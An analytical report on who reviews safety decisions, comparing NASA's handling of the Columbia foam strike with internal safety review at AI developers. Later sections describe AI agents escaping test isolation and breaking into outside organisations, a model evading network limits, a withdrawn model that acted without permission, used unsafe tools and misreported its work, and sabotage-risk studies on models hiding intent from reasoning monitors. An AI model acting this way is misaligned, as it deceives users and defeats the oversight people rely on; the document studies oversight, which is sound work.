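Film of Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003 showed a large piece of foam hitting the left wing about 80 seconds after takeoff, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The US military might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA (2011) noted in a case study that formal procedures for asking the military had long existed, though the agency had rarely used them.

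Managers received three separate requests for pictures. The head of the group that studied launch films asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, on 17 January. On 21 January a manager at United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, asked another NASA manager, Lambert Austin, who phoned the Defense Department to find out what getting the pictures would take. The same day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed his own managers to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

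Hale called a Defense Department representative on the morning of 22 January, and the military began to look for suitable telescopes and other equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers she asked said they had none, and she ended the request within 90 minutes of Hale's call without ever asking the team that was analysing the damage.

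That team heard that it would get pictures only if it had a "mandatory need" for them. When the board later asked what this meant, most of the team shrugged. They needed pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but they had to show that it might be dangerous before they could get them. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

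Ham had a stake in the answer because she was due to help manage the next launch, about a month later, and NASA's rules would have delayed it if the foam turned out to be a serious problem. Such a stake makes a bad decision more likely, but not inevitable. Hale was due to do the same job on that launch, and he had asked for the pictures.

The programme's managers also gave technical reasons. According to Spaceflight Now, the shuttle's manager, Ronald Dittemore, said after the accident that pictures would not have been sharp enough to show damage to individual tiles, and that an analysis by Boeing had been reassuring. Both reasons are weak. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp the military's pictures were, and the engineers presented the analysis on 24 January, two days after Ham had ended the request. She had also said that nothing could be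 done about any damage, but managers had not studied whether this was true.

Safety officials had several chances to step in. Mike Card, of the headquarters safety office, spoke to O'Connor and a safety manager at Johnson about taking pictures. The Johnson manager had heard that the strike was within NASA's past experience, and O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. A week later Card discussed the military's offer of help with the head of space flight, who would accept it only if taking pictures did not interfere with the mission. The military did not take any pictures.

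O'Connor could presumably have gone to the administrator. But the decision was not his to make, and he had no engineering team of his own to tell him the programme was wrong, so deferring to the people with the data must have seemed reasonable. The mission lacked a reviewer who was responsible for deciding whether an unusual event was dangerous, and who had engineers to investigate it and the power to order pictures.

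Even such a reviewer might have dropped the matter. At a meeting on 27 January, Rocha and other engineers at Johnson agreed that the damage did not endanger the flight, although most of the centre's structural engineers still wanted pictures. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven crew members.

The board's first answer to this problem was a routine check that needed no reviewer. In April 2003, it recommended that NASA photograph the shuttle in orbit on every flight, according to Route Fifty's *Crash probe panel urges in-flight shuttle imagery* (2003). Under such a rule, engineers do not have to prove that they need the pictures, and managers do not have to weigh them against the schedule. When an organisation knows in advance which check it will want, making it routine may work better than giving someone the power to demand it.

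### An authority with its own money

Routine checks cannot cover every surprise, so the board also wanted to take control of technical requirements away from the programme. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, study hazards across the whole shuttle, and verify for itself that each flight was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

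Suppose a valve fails a test three weeks before launch and replacing it would take two months. Under the old arrangement, the programme could weigh the valve's risk against the launch date and give itself a waiver. Under the board's proposal, the programme's manager could still argue that the valve was safe enough, but the decision would belong to an engineer whose budget stayed the same whether the shuttle flew or not.

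One worry is that an engineer with no responsibility for the schedule will refuse too often. The board responded mainly by citing organisations that had separated technical authority from programme management and still got their work done. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, which it started after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, managers could not adjust safety requirements without approval from the people responsible for them. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

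These examples show that a separate authority is workable, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. The board chose organisations with good records and did not look for any with a similar structure and a bad record. The rocket figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and military and commercial launches may have differed in ways other than who checked them. The Navy's reactor programme also trained its people relentlessly, encouraged dissent, and kept each director for at least eight years, any of which could account for some of its success.

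### The case for staying close to the work

Safety engineers who work beside the designers hear about problems early and understand them better. A reviewer in another building may learn of a problem only when it reaches a formal meeting, after the programme has settled on an explanation. The board accepted much of this. It criticised NASA for separating system safety engineering, the study of how a whole system can fail, so far from ordinary engineering that it had little effect on the shuttle's design. In the Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, the engineers who owned the technical requirements were also responsible for safety.

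The film analysts were among the most worried people during Columbia's flight. They noticed the strike within a day and asked for pictures almost immediately, while NASA's highest safety official deferred to the programme.

The damage analysis shows even more clearly why knowledge matters. Boeing engineers used a computer model called Crater, which experienced staff in California had always run or supervised. Boeing had just moved this work to Houston, where the engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before. The foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to test the model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the team discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces. The board thought the California engineers might have warned against using Crater in this way, but nobody asked them. A safety official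 with full authority but no knowledge of Crater would probably have missed the problem too.

Reviewers who work closely with a programme can also become too used to its problems. Foam had been coming off the tank for 22 years without destroying a shuttle, and people who had seen it many times came to regard it as a maintenance problem. The board worried that inspectors at Kennedy would likewise become too familiar with the work they checked.

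NASA could have made its safety engineers more independent while keeping much of their knowledge of the design. An engineer can work with the designers every day while someone outside the programme pays him, appraises him and backs him when he refuses a waiver. He may still come to share the designers' assumptions, but the programme can't punish him for questioning them.

### What NASA did next

NASA first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to engineers called warrant holders, each responsible for a system or a technical field. Within about two years the agency dropped the warrants and ran the authority through the engineering organisations at its centres, with parallel lines for safety and for astronauts' health. It made the change apparently mainly because the warrants created a second chain of engineers alongside the centres' own, which made it unclear who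 was responsible for a technical decision. The new design put authority closer to the work, but a centre can lose jobs if it loses a programme, so its leaders still have some of the interest that the board wanted to remove.

It is hard to tell how well either version worked. Warwick reported that the board wanted NASA to carry out 15 of its 29 recommendations before the shuttle flew again. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15. When Discovery flew in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, and NASA stopped flights again to redesign it. The task group's count measured how far NASA had followed the recommendations, and is weak evidence of whether a technical authority would stand up to a programme under pressure.

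The shuttle's later safety record doesn't settle the question either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22, before retiring the shuttle in 2011. At the earlier loss rate, it would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 flights safely.

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had serious technical problems as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024. FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reports that investigators found leadership mistakes and cultural problems as well as faulty hardware and gaps in testing. In a statement that NASA published with the findings, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, stressed that although Boeing had built the spacecraft, NASA had accepted it and launched the crew. These findings are a reason not to assume that the reforms after Columbia fixed NASA's culture, but they are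 too general to show whether technical authority itself failed.

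## Who reviews safety decisions inside AI developers?

Most reviewers work for the executives whose projects they judge. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates appoints the main safety reviewers, provides their resources and makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also left these decisions mainly to senior managers, some of whom lead research.

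A company that builds the most capable AI models makes three main safety decisions about each one: whether to start or continue a large training run, whether to let its own staff use the model, and whether to release it to customers. Training alone can be dangerous if the model can break out of the computers where the company tests it. Staff may then use the model for months to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it.

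Saying no gets harder at each stage, as it did for the Atomic Energy Commission once a company had built its reactor. A company that cancels a training run in the first week loses a week of computing, while one that cancels a finished model loses the whole investment and perhaps its lead over a competitor. But reviewers know least about a model at the start, so they can't do all their work then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore treats research, internal use and release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

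### OpenAI's reviewers

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They cover three kinds of AI ability that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

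In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for its ability to attack computers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases.

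| Question | What OpenAI's framework provides |
|---|---|
| Who proposes a release? | Not stated |
| Who reviews it? | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments |
| Who decides? | The chief executive, or a person he designates |
| Who pays for the safety work? | The same executive is responsible for its resources |
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The same executive, for one-year terms |
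| Who can remove them early? | Not stated |
| Does a reviewer's dissent reach the board? | No route stated, but a board committee can ask for reports |

OpenAI uses one-year terms to bring in new people. The terms also let an executive who is tired of a stubborn reviewer replace her without giving a reason, because he can decline to reappoint her when her term ends instead of removing her.

He also appoints the group's chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. If four of seven members thought a model too dangerous and the chair disagreed, the group could still recommend release. The executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". This prevents reviewers from blocking a launch by never finishing their review, but it also removes their power to delay.

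The board's Safety and Security Committee is much more independent. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Under the framework, the board can also reverse a decision or order a different one.

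This gives people outside management real power, provided they find out what the disagreement was about. The committee can demand reports, and OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. A director who asked for those records might find the objection, if somebody had written it down. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns. But a reviewer may think a decision reckless even though it breaks no rule, and she would have to decide on her own to go over the chief executive's head. At NASA, Rodney Rocha wrote an angry email about the missing pictures of Columbia's wing but never sent it, largely because he too would have had to go over his superiors' heads.

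### One release, step by step

Suppose a research team at OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security holes, and wants to release it in six weeks.

Staff first check whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, so this one clearly qualifies. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, one of the few questions on which its decision is final under the framework.

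Staff then run automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability, such as asking the model to break into a practice network. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, because an attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI has decided in advance which scores would be worrying, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report.

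Once the model exceeds the worrying score, the group can conclude that the model has reached High or ask for a closer look, perhaps by outside experts. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how good the tests were, and not just the score. This is sensible because a test can be badly designed, but it also lets the group interpret a worrying score optimistically.

If the group concludes that the model has High capability, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains. For example, they might report that a filter blocks 90% of requests for help with a serious attack, and that OpenAI will ban users who keep trying.

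The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the filter, or find the protections inadequate and suggest better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep requests for more work "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk, which makes the launch schedule partly the reviewers' concern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, by contrast, wanted NASA's technical authority to have no responsibility for schedule.

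The chief executive or his designate then decides whether to wait three months, release the model only to a few trusted customers, or accept the remaining risk and launch on time. The board's committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The reviewers and the research team have different managers for most of this process, but they all ultimately report to the chief executive. He is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, so he benefits from the launches he decides on. This is closest to the "internal" arrangement in the National Research Council's classification, with no financial independence.

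Leaving this decision to the chief executive is defensible. Somebody has to weigh a model's danger against its usefulness, and he will take much of the blame if it causes a disaster. He also sees the whole company, while a safety reviewer sees one part. The argument is strongest for harms that would quickly and obviously be traced to OpenAI. It is weaker if the model slightly raises the chance of a terrible attack in the next ten years, because he is certain to feel the cost of a delay this quarter.

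The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and it would benefit from weaker safeguards.

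### Safety under a research executive

When its head of safety left in July 2026, OpenAI put the safety department under Mia Glaese and widened her job to vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report in Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would let safety engineers influence model development, product design and launch decisions much earlier.

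NASA's experience with its film analysts supports Chen's argument, and an early warning can also be easy to act on. But the people who test a model and at least some researchers now share a superior, Glaese, who ranks well below the chief executive. Glaese may therefore settle a dispute between them before the advisory group knows about it.

It matters a great deal which of her two roles takes priority when they conflict. In August she told reporters why OpenAI had held back some training after a security breach. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying the work would stay on hold for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. So an executive with both roles can be firm, but she was speaking just after a public embarrassment, when the whole company had a strong reason to be careful.

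The fate of the team that assessed catastrophic risks is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that the Financial Times had reported its disbandment in July, and that OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Both accounts could be partly true if the same people now do the work under different managers. That change would still matter, because the advisory group has no laboratory of its own and depends on reports from such staff.

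Safety work also competes with research for computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A research team that loses that much compute has a reason to argue that the monitoring is excessive, and the executive who settles the argument also wants the research finished.

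### Vetoes over training runs

Reviewers may get more power over training than they have over releases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, should not continue without structured safety documents. OpenAI would ideally like these to be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It called this an aspiration and was still writing a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice.

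*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how review is meant to work under OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The training team writes its case, and another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk. The team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.

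The written dissent adds the opponent that safety review usually lacks, which is close to what Dewatripont and Tirole recommended. The dissenter should also have access to the private test results, which outside advocates usually don't have. But his career still depends on the company, and someone managers assign to object may do so less forcefully than a real opponent would.

Because each of the three reviewers has a veto, the arrangement is about as independent as its most independent member. A research executive who reviewed a run alone could approve it out of bias, but here she can't approve anything unless the other two agree. Including her therefore does little harm, and she may notice a technical problem that they miss.

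How much protection the three vetoes give depends on how independently the three leaders judge. Suppose each would recognise and stop a dangerous run 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the danger in about 6% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if they rely on the same report and follow the same chief executive's lead, they may all make the same mistake. In the worst case, the danger gets through 40% of the time, as often as it would with a single veto.

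The guidelines also hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, and they give the board's committee access to the case. Making safety part of a researcher's appraisal could help a lot, because it gives the proponent a reason to look for problems. But it could also discourage him from reporting them if his manager marks him down for the problems themselves rather than for hiding them.

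OpenAI was still implementing these rules in late September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted the rules would be enough but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' safety policies, including those of all four developers here. The companies largely agree that some abilities should trigger stronger protection, but their 2025 policies differ in how they organise the people who judge those abilities.

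| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designate |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with advice from internal and sometimes outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils on safety and responsibility | Company governance bodies, which can include those councils |
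| Meta | Research or product teams, with reviewers from other fields as needed | A leadership team |

Anthropic last changed its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, when it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan therefore helped both to direct the research and to decide whether its results were safe enough. He knew the models better than almost any outsider could, but he also had about as large a stake in them as anyone.

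Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it balanced this partly by keeping the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust informed. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. If the two executives decided to go ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share the decision and the feedback on it with both bodies. Employees could also report breaches of the policy anonymously, normally to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but reports about his own conduct were supposed to go to the board.

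In 2025, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg, led the council that advised on the most serious risks, while the chief operating officer and the head of responsibility ran the wider review council. A council can be fairer than one person because its members may have different interests, but adding members does little to make it fairer if they all depend on the same laboratory's success.

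Meta's arrangement gave the proponents the most open role, since the research or product team helped review the risks that remained after safeguards. The team's knowledge is useful there, but it would be safer for the team to explain the model and leave the judgment to others, just as a grant panel might let a specialist speak but not vote.

All these reviewers also rely heavily on tests that the developers run themselves. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies, despite calls for independent assessment. Even a reviewer with no stake in a launch can be misled if the launch team chose an easy test.

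### Internal auditors who report to the board

An internal audit team could check whether these reviews work, and the company would not have to share its secrets with outsiders. Schuett (2023) proposes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that each developer set one up. Like internal auditors elsewhere, the team would report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

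Such an auditor would review past releases, not decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, for example, she might check, for the last ten releases, whether the Safety Advisory Group saw every bad test result, how often the chief executive overruled the group, and whether anyone recorded the objections. If staff had omitted worrying results from three reports, she would tell the board. This might come too late for those three releases, but staff writing the next report would know that someone might compare it with the raw results.

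Schuett expects three main benefits. Auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and give employees someone to take concerns to. The third would fill the gap in OpenAI's framework, because a worried reviewer could speak to someone whose job was to tell the board.

He also admits three limits: audits slow people down, senior managers can win the auditors over despite the reporting line, and auditors can catch only the bad practices they recognise. An accountant can easily see that a form lacks a signature, but he may not know that a test of hacking skill was far too easy. The people who would know are mostly building the models. The National Research Council found a similar problem with software reviewers.

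The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger financial controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. But this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and fraud is easier to recognise than a dangerous ability that no model has had before. Schuett thinks AI developers should adopt internal audit, as most listed companies already have, even if it turns out not to be enough.

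In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it such as access controls and monitoring, or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most, interfere the most with launches, and go out of date as people discover new ways round a model's safeguards. They also don't prevent theft of the model. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and less disruptive, and they stay valid longer.

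The last of these advantages may be smaller than the authors think. They expect a company's governance to change infrequently, but between July and September 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety department, began to rewrite its main framework and published new rules for stopping training runs. An auditor who finished examining the company's decision-making in June would have had to redo much of the work by October.

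A company can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own employees know the work and are less likely to leak secrets, but they may hesitate to criticise colleagues. An outside firm is more independent but has less context and less access. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls how much each one sees. For instance, one specialist might read the safety policies, while another examines the monitoring system in a secure room for two weeks.

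The mixture keeps more of the knowledge and some of the independence, but a lot depends on the chief auditor. If she picks the specialists and chooses what they see, a chief executive who wins her over has largely won them over too. It would help if the board approved the specialists and could speak to them without her.

Deciding how often to audit is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company with an annual audit would release about three between audits. Audits every three or six months would keep up better, and some checks could run continuously. For example, a computer could easily confirm each night that the monitoring system was on. But frequent audits take time from the safety staff as well as from the researchers, and in a small safety team this could mean fewer tests. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest different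 schedules for different subjects, with quick extra reviews when something unexpected happens.

### What the law requires

European and Californian rules require some internal oversight, but they allow the executives who gain from a launch to make the final decision.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies commit to "defining clear responsibilities" for managing severe risks at every level of the organisation. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company must also make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and that the results must go to the board or a similar body. The code names a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit as examples, but lets the company decide how to staff the work.

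Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the code, makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks in Europe. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiaries' directors, so the independence of these directors depends on whom OpenAI appoints. The document mentions legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit team, though the fuller version that regulators see may name one.

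California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state can fine a company that breaks its own published rules. But because the company writes those rules, it could comply with a framework under which the head of research reviews her own models, as long as it described this arrangement accurately and followed it.

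SB 53 does more for a reviewer who is overruled. It requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A safety reviewer at OpenAI who thought a launch was reckless would therefore have a legal route to the board, even though the company's framework doesn't describe one. But if she reported her concern a week before the launch, the directors might not see it until nearly three months after the launch.

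## Has separate review changed what AI developers do?

Separate reviewers have corrected what AI developers publish and sped up some changes in how they train models. It is much harder to find a case where one stopped something a company's leaders wanted to do. The clearest recent refusal came when OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, but the people who found the problems worked for OpenAI.

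| Episode | Who checked the work | How separate they were | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | An internal team and METR | A different team, and a different employer | Anthropic revised the report and changed some training sooner |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's safety staff | Same company, under an executive who also oversaw research | OpenAI cancelled the release |
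| Escapes during tests, 2026 | METR, after the OpenAI attack | A different employer | Both companies paused some work and tightened controls |
| Superalignment, 2023-24 | A safety research team | Its own leaders, but the company's computers | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Meta's product reviews, 2025 | Human reviewers, then mostly software | Less than before | Meta cut jobs in risk review |

### Anthropic's sabotage report

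*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) examines whether the company's Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work without being asked, for example by tampering with safety experiments or copying itself to outside computers. It rates the risk that this would contribute to a catastrophe as very low, but not completely negligible. The project took about six months. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that most of that time went on asking people around the company what would happen if the model did something strange: who would see it, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond.

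Two groups reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had not written the report, checked its facts and wrote a critique. The other group was METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to Bowman. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR staff read unredacted drafts, questioned Anthropic's employees in a shared chat channel, and saw the internal team's critique. Anthropic could check METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

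METR's most useful contribution came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions one by one. Several concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If a company penalises a model in training whenever it writes that it plans to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop writing about it. In the second case, the monitors will miss the cheating.

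Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final version, Anthropic (2025) admitted to "internal miscommunications" that had become clear only because of METR's questions.

The internal team had access to the same information but had not found the mistake. Its members may have shared their colleagues' beliefs about how the training worked, whereas METR had to ask. Without METR, Anthropic would probably have published the wrong answer, and readers would have trusted the monitoring too much. The effect on training is less certain. Anthropic credits METR with helping to accelerate changes in its practices, which suggests that the changes might have come later anyway.

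METR still had three significant disagreements with the published report. It thought that a model could learn to hide bad goals without ever reasoning about hiding them. For a similar reason, it thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that Opus 4 had behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. It also could not tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR pointed out that existing models might already be able to do such things if nobody had taken any precautions.

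METR's smaller complaints were often about weak evidence. For example, Anthropic had planted odd habits in experimental models and shown that its auditors could find them. METR thought this showed little because the habits were broad, common and easy to trigger. Auditors who can find such habits may still miss one that appears once in a million conversations.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9. These counts measure the improvement only roughly, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had answered others outside the report. Both sets of reviewers agreed the risk was low. Bowman and colleagues accepted most of the criticisms and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

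The reviewers also had no decision to influence. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, five months before it published the report, and company policy did not require a report for a model at that level of ability. METR had to take many answers on trust. It could interview only one employee to check them, and could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the model. Separate review would face a harder test if a reviewer thought the risk was high while a launch was pending.

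Anthropic has since made such reports routine for its most advanced models. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, then a revised version received on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic risk report, the second of which anticipated changes that Anthropic was about to make. Anthropic therefore seems to revise its reports fairly reliably in response to METR's criticism. These exchanges are weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if METR told it not to use a model.

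### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's own safety team had found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users a false account of what it had done.

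Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But the press accounts attribute the decision only to the company. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designated was to make such a decision after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The accounts do not show whether the group recommended cancellation or whether any executive had wanted to launch.

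Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The worry is reasonable, since a company that can cancel a release on its own authority can also approve the next one that way.

The decision is some evidence that reviewers can refuse without being structurally separate. Two months earlier, OpenAI had put its safety department under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, yet it still gave up a finished model just before an event at which it had often launched products.

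But several things made this refusal easier than most. The model's faults would have annoyed customers, who would probably stop using an AI agent that was asked to tidy a folder, sent the files to an outside service and then denied it. A product manager who cared only about sales might have wanted a delay too. OpenAI also had other things to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had added two other models to its range the week before and expected to release more soon. It may also recover part of its investment by using the underlying model for further training, which is possible according to Origo's Hungarian report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

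OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the summer's security breaches, and its chief executive had just endorsed a call for slower development. Without the safety team, the company might have released the model to a few customers first, or launched it and withdrawn it after complaints. The team may have contributed most by measuring the problem early enough for executives to act on it, even if they needed little persuading.

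Earlier that month OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards because of its Critical rating for hacking. A company can keep a dangerous skill from most customers by blocking certain requests. It is harder to restrict a model that tends to ignore its limits, because it may ignore any new ones too.

The researchers and the safety staff also had conflicting goals. OpenAI had trained GPT-6.1 Astra to keep going when it met an obstacle, and Jain said it had improved on "laziness". The persistence that helps a model get past a bug is dangerous when the obstacle is a missing permission. Reviewers who understand how training produced both the useful and the dangerous behavior are more likely to suggest a fix than to say only yes or no.

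### The July 2026 incidents

The breaches of July 2026 began in tests meant to show how dangerous the models were. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computers. The agents escaped from their isolated system and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

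METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

At both companies, any review these tests received beforehand failed to catch gaps in the isolation. The formal rules also applied mostly to release, which nobody was proposing here. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so its framework did not require safeguards during development.

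The testers also had two roles, because anyone who runs a hacking test is both helping to review the model and proposing a risky experiment. A tester may want realistic conditions, with working tools and plausible targets, because they give better evidence, but they also make an escape more dangerous. An organisation can therefore have excellent reviewers for its models but no one to review the experiments those reviewers run.

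Both companies changed a lot in the following months. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI disconnected its training systems for advanced models from the live internet and surrounded them with several layers of isolation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also proposed the written safety arguments and vetoes for large training runs described in the previous section.

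OpenAI's monitoring is easier to assess because the company tried it on a recording of the July attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, software first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other AI models then read the model's reasoning and actions and alert a person if something looks serious. On the recording, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face.

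This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what had happened, and the next attack may look different. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. In a second escape, on 20 September, a model in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Business Today reports that the system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. According to Mint, OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert.

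At that speed OpenAI would still have had more than a day to spare in July, but a faster attack could have succeeded before anyone stopped it. Nearly all the delay came after a person had started to look. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without the research team building its own off switch. The slowest step is now likely to be deciding to give the order. A night monitor who can stop a run herself will be much quicker than one who has to wake the project's manager.

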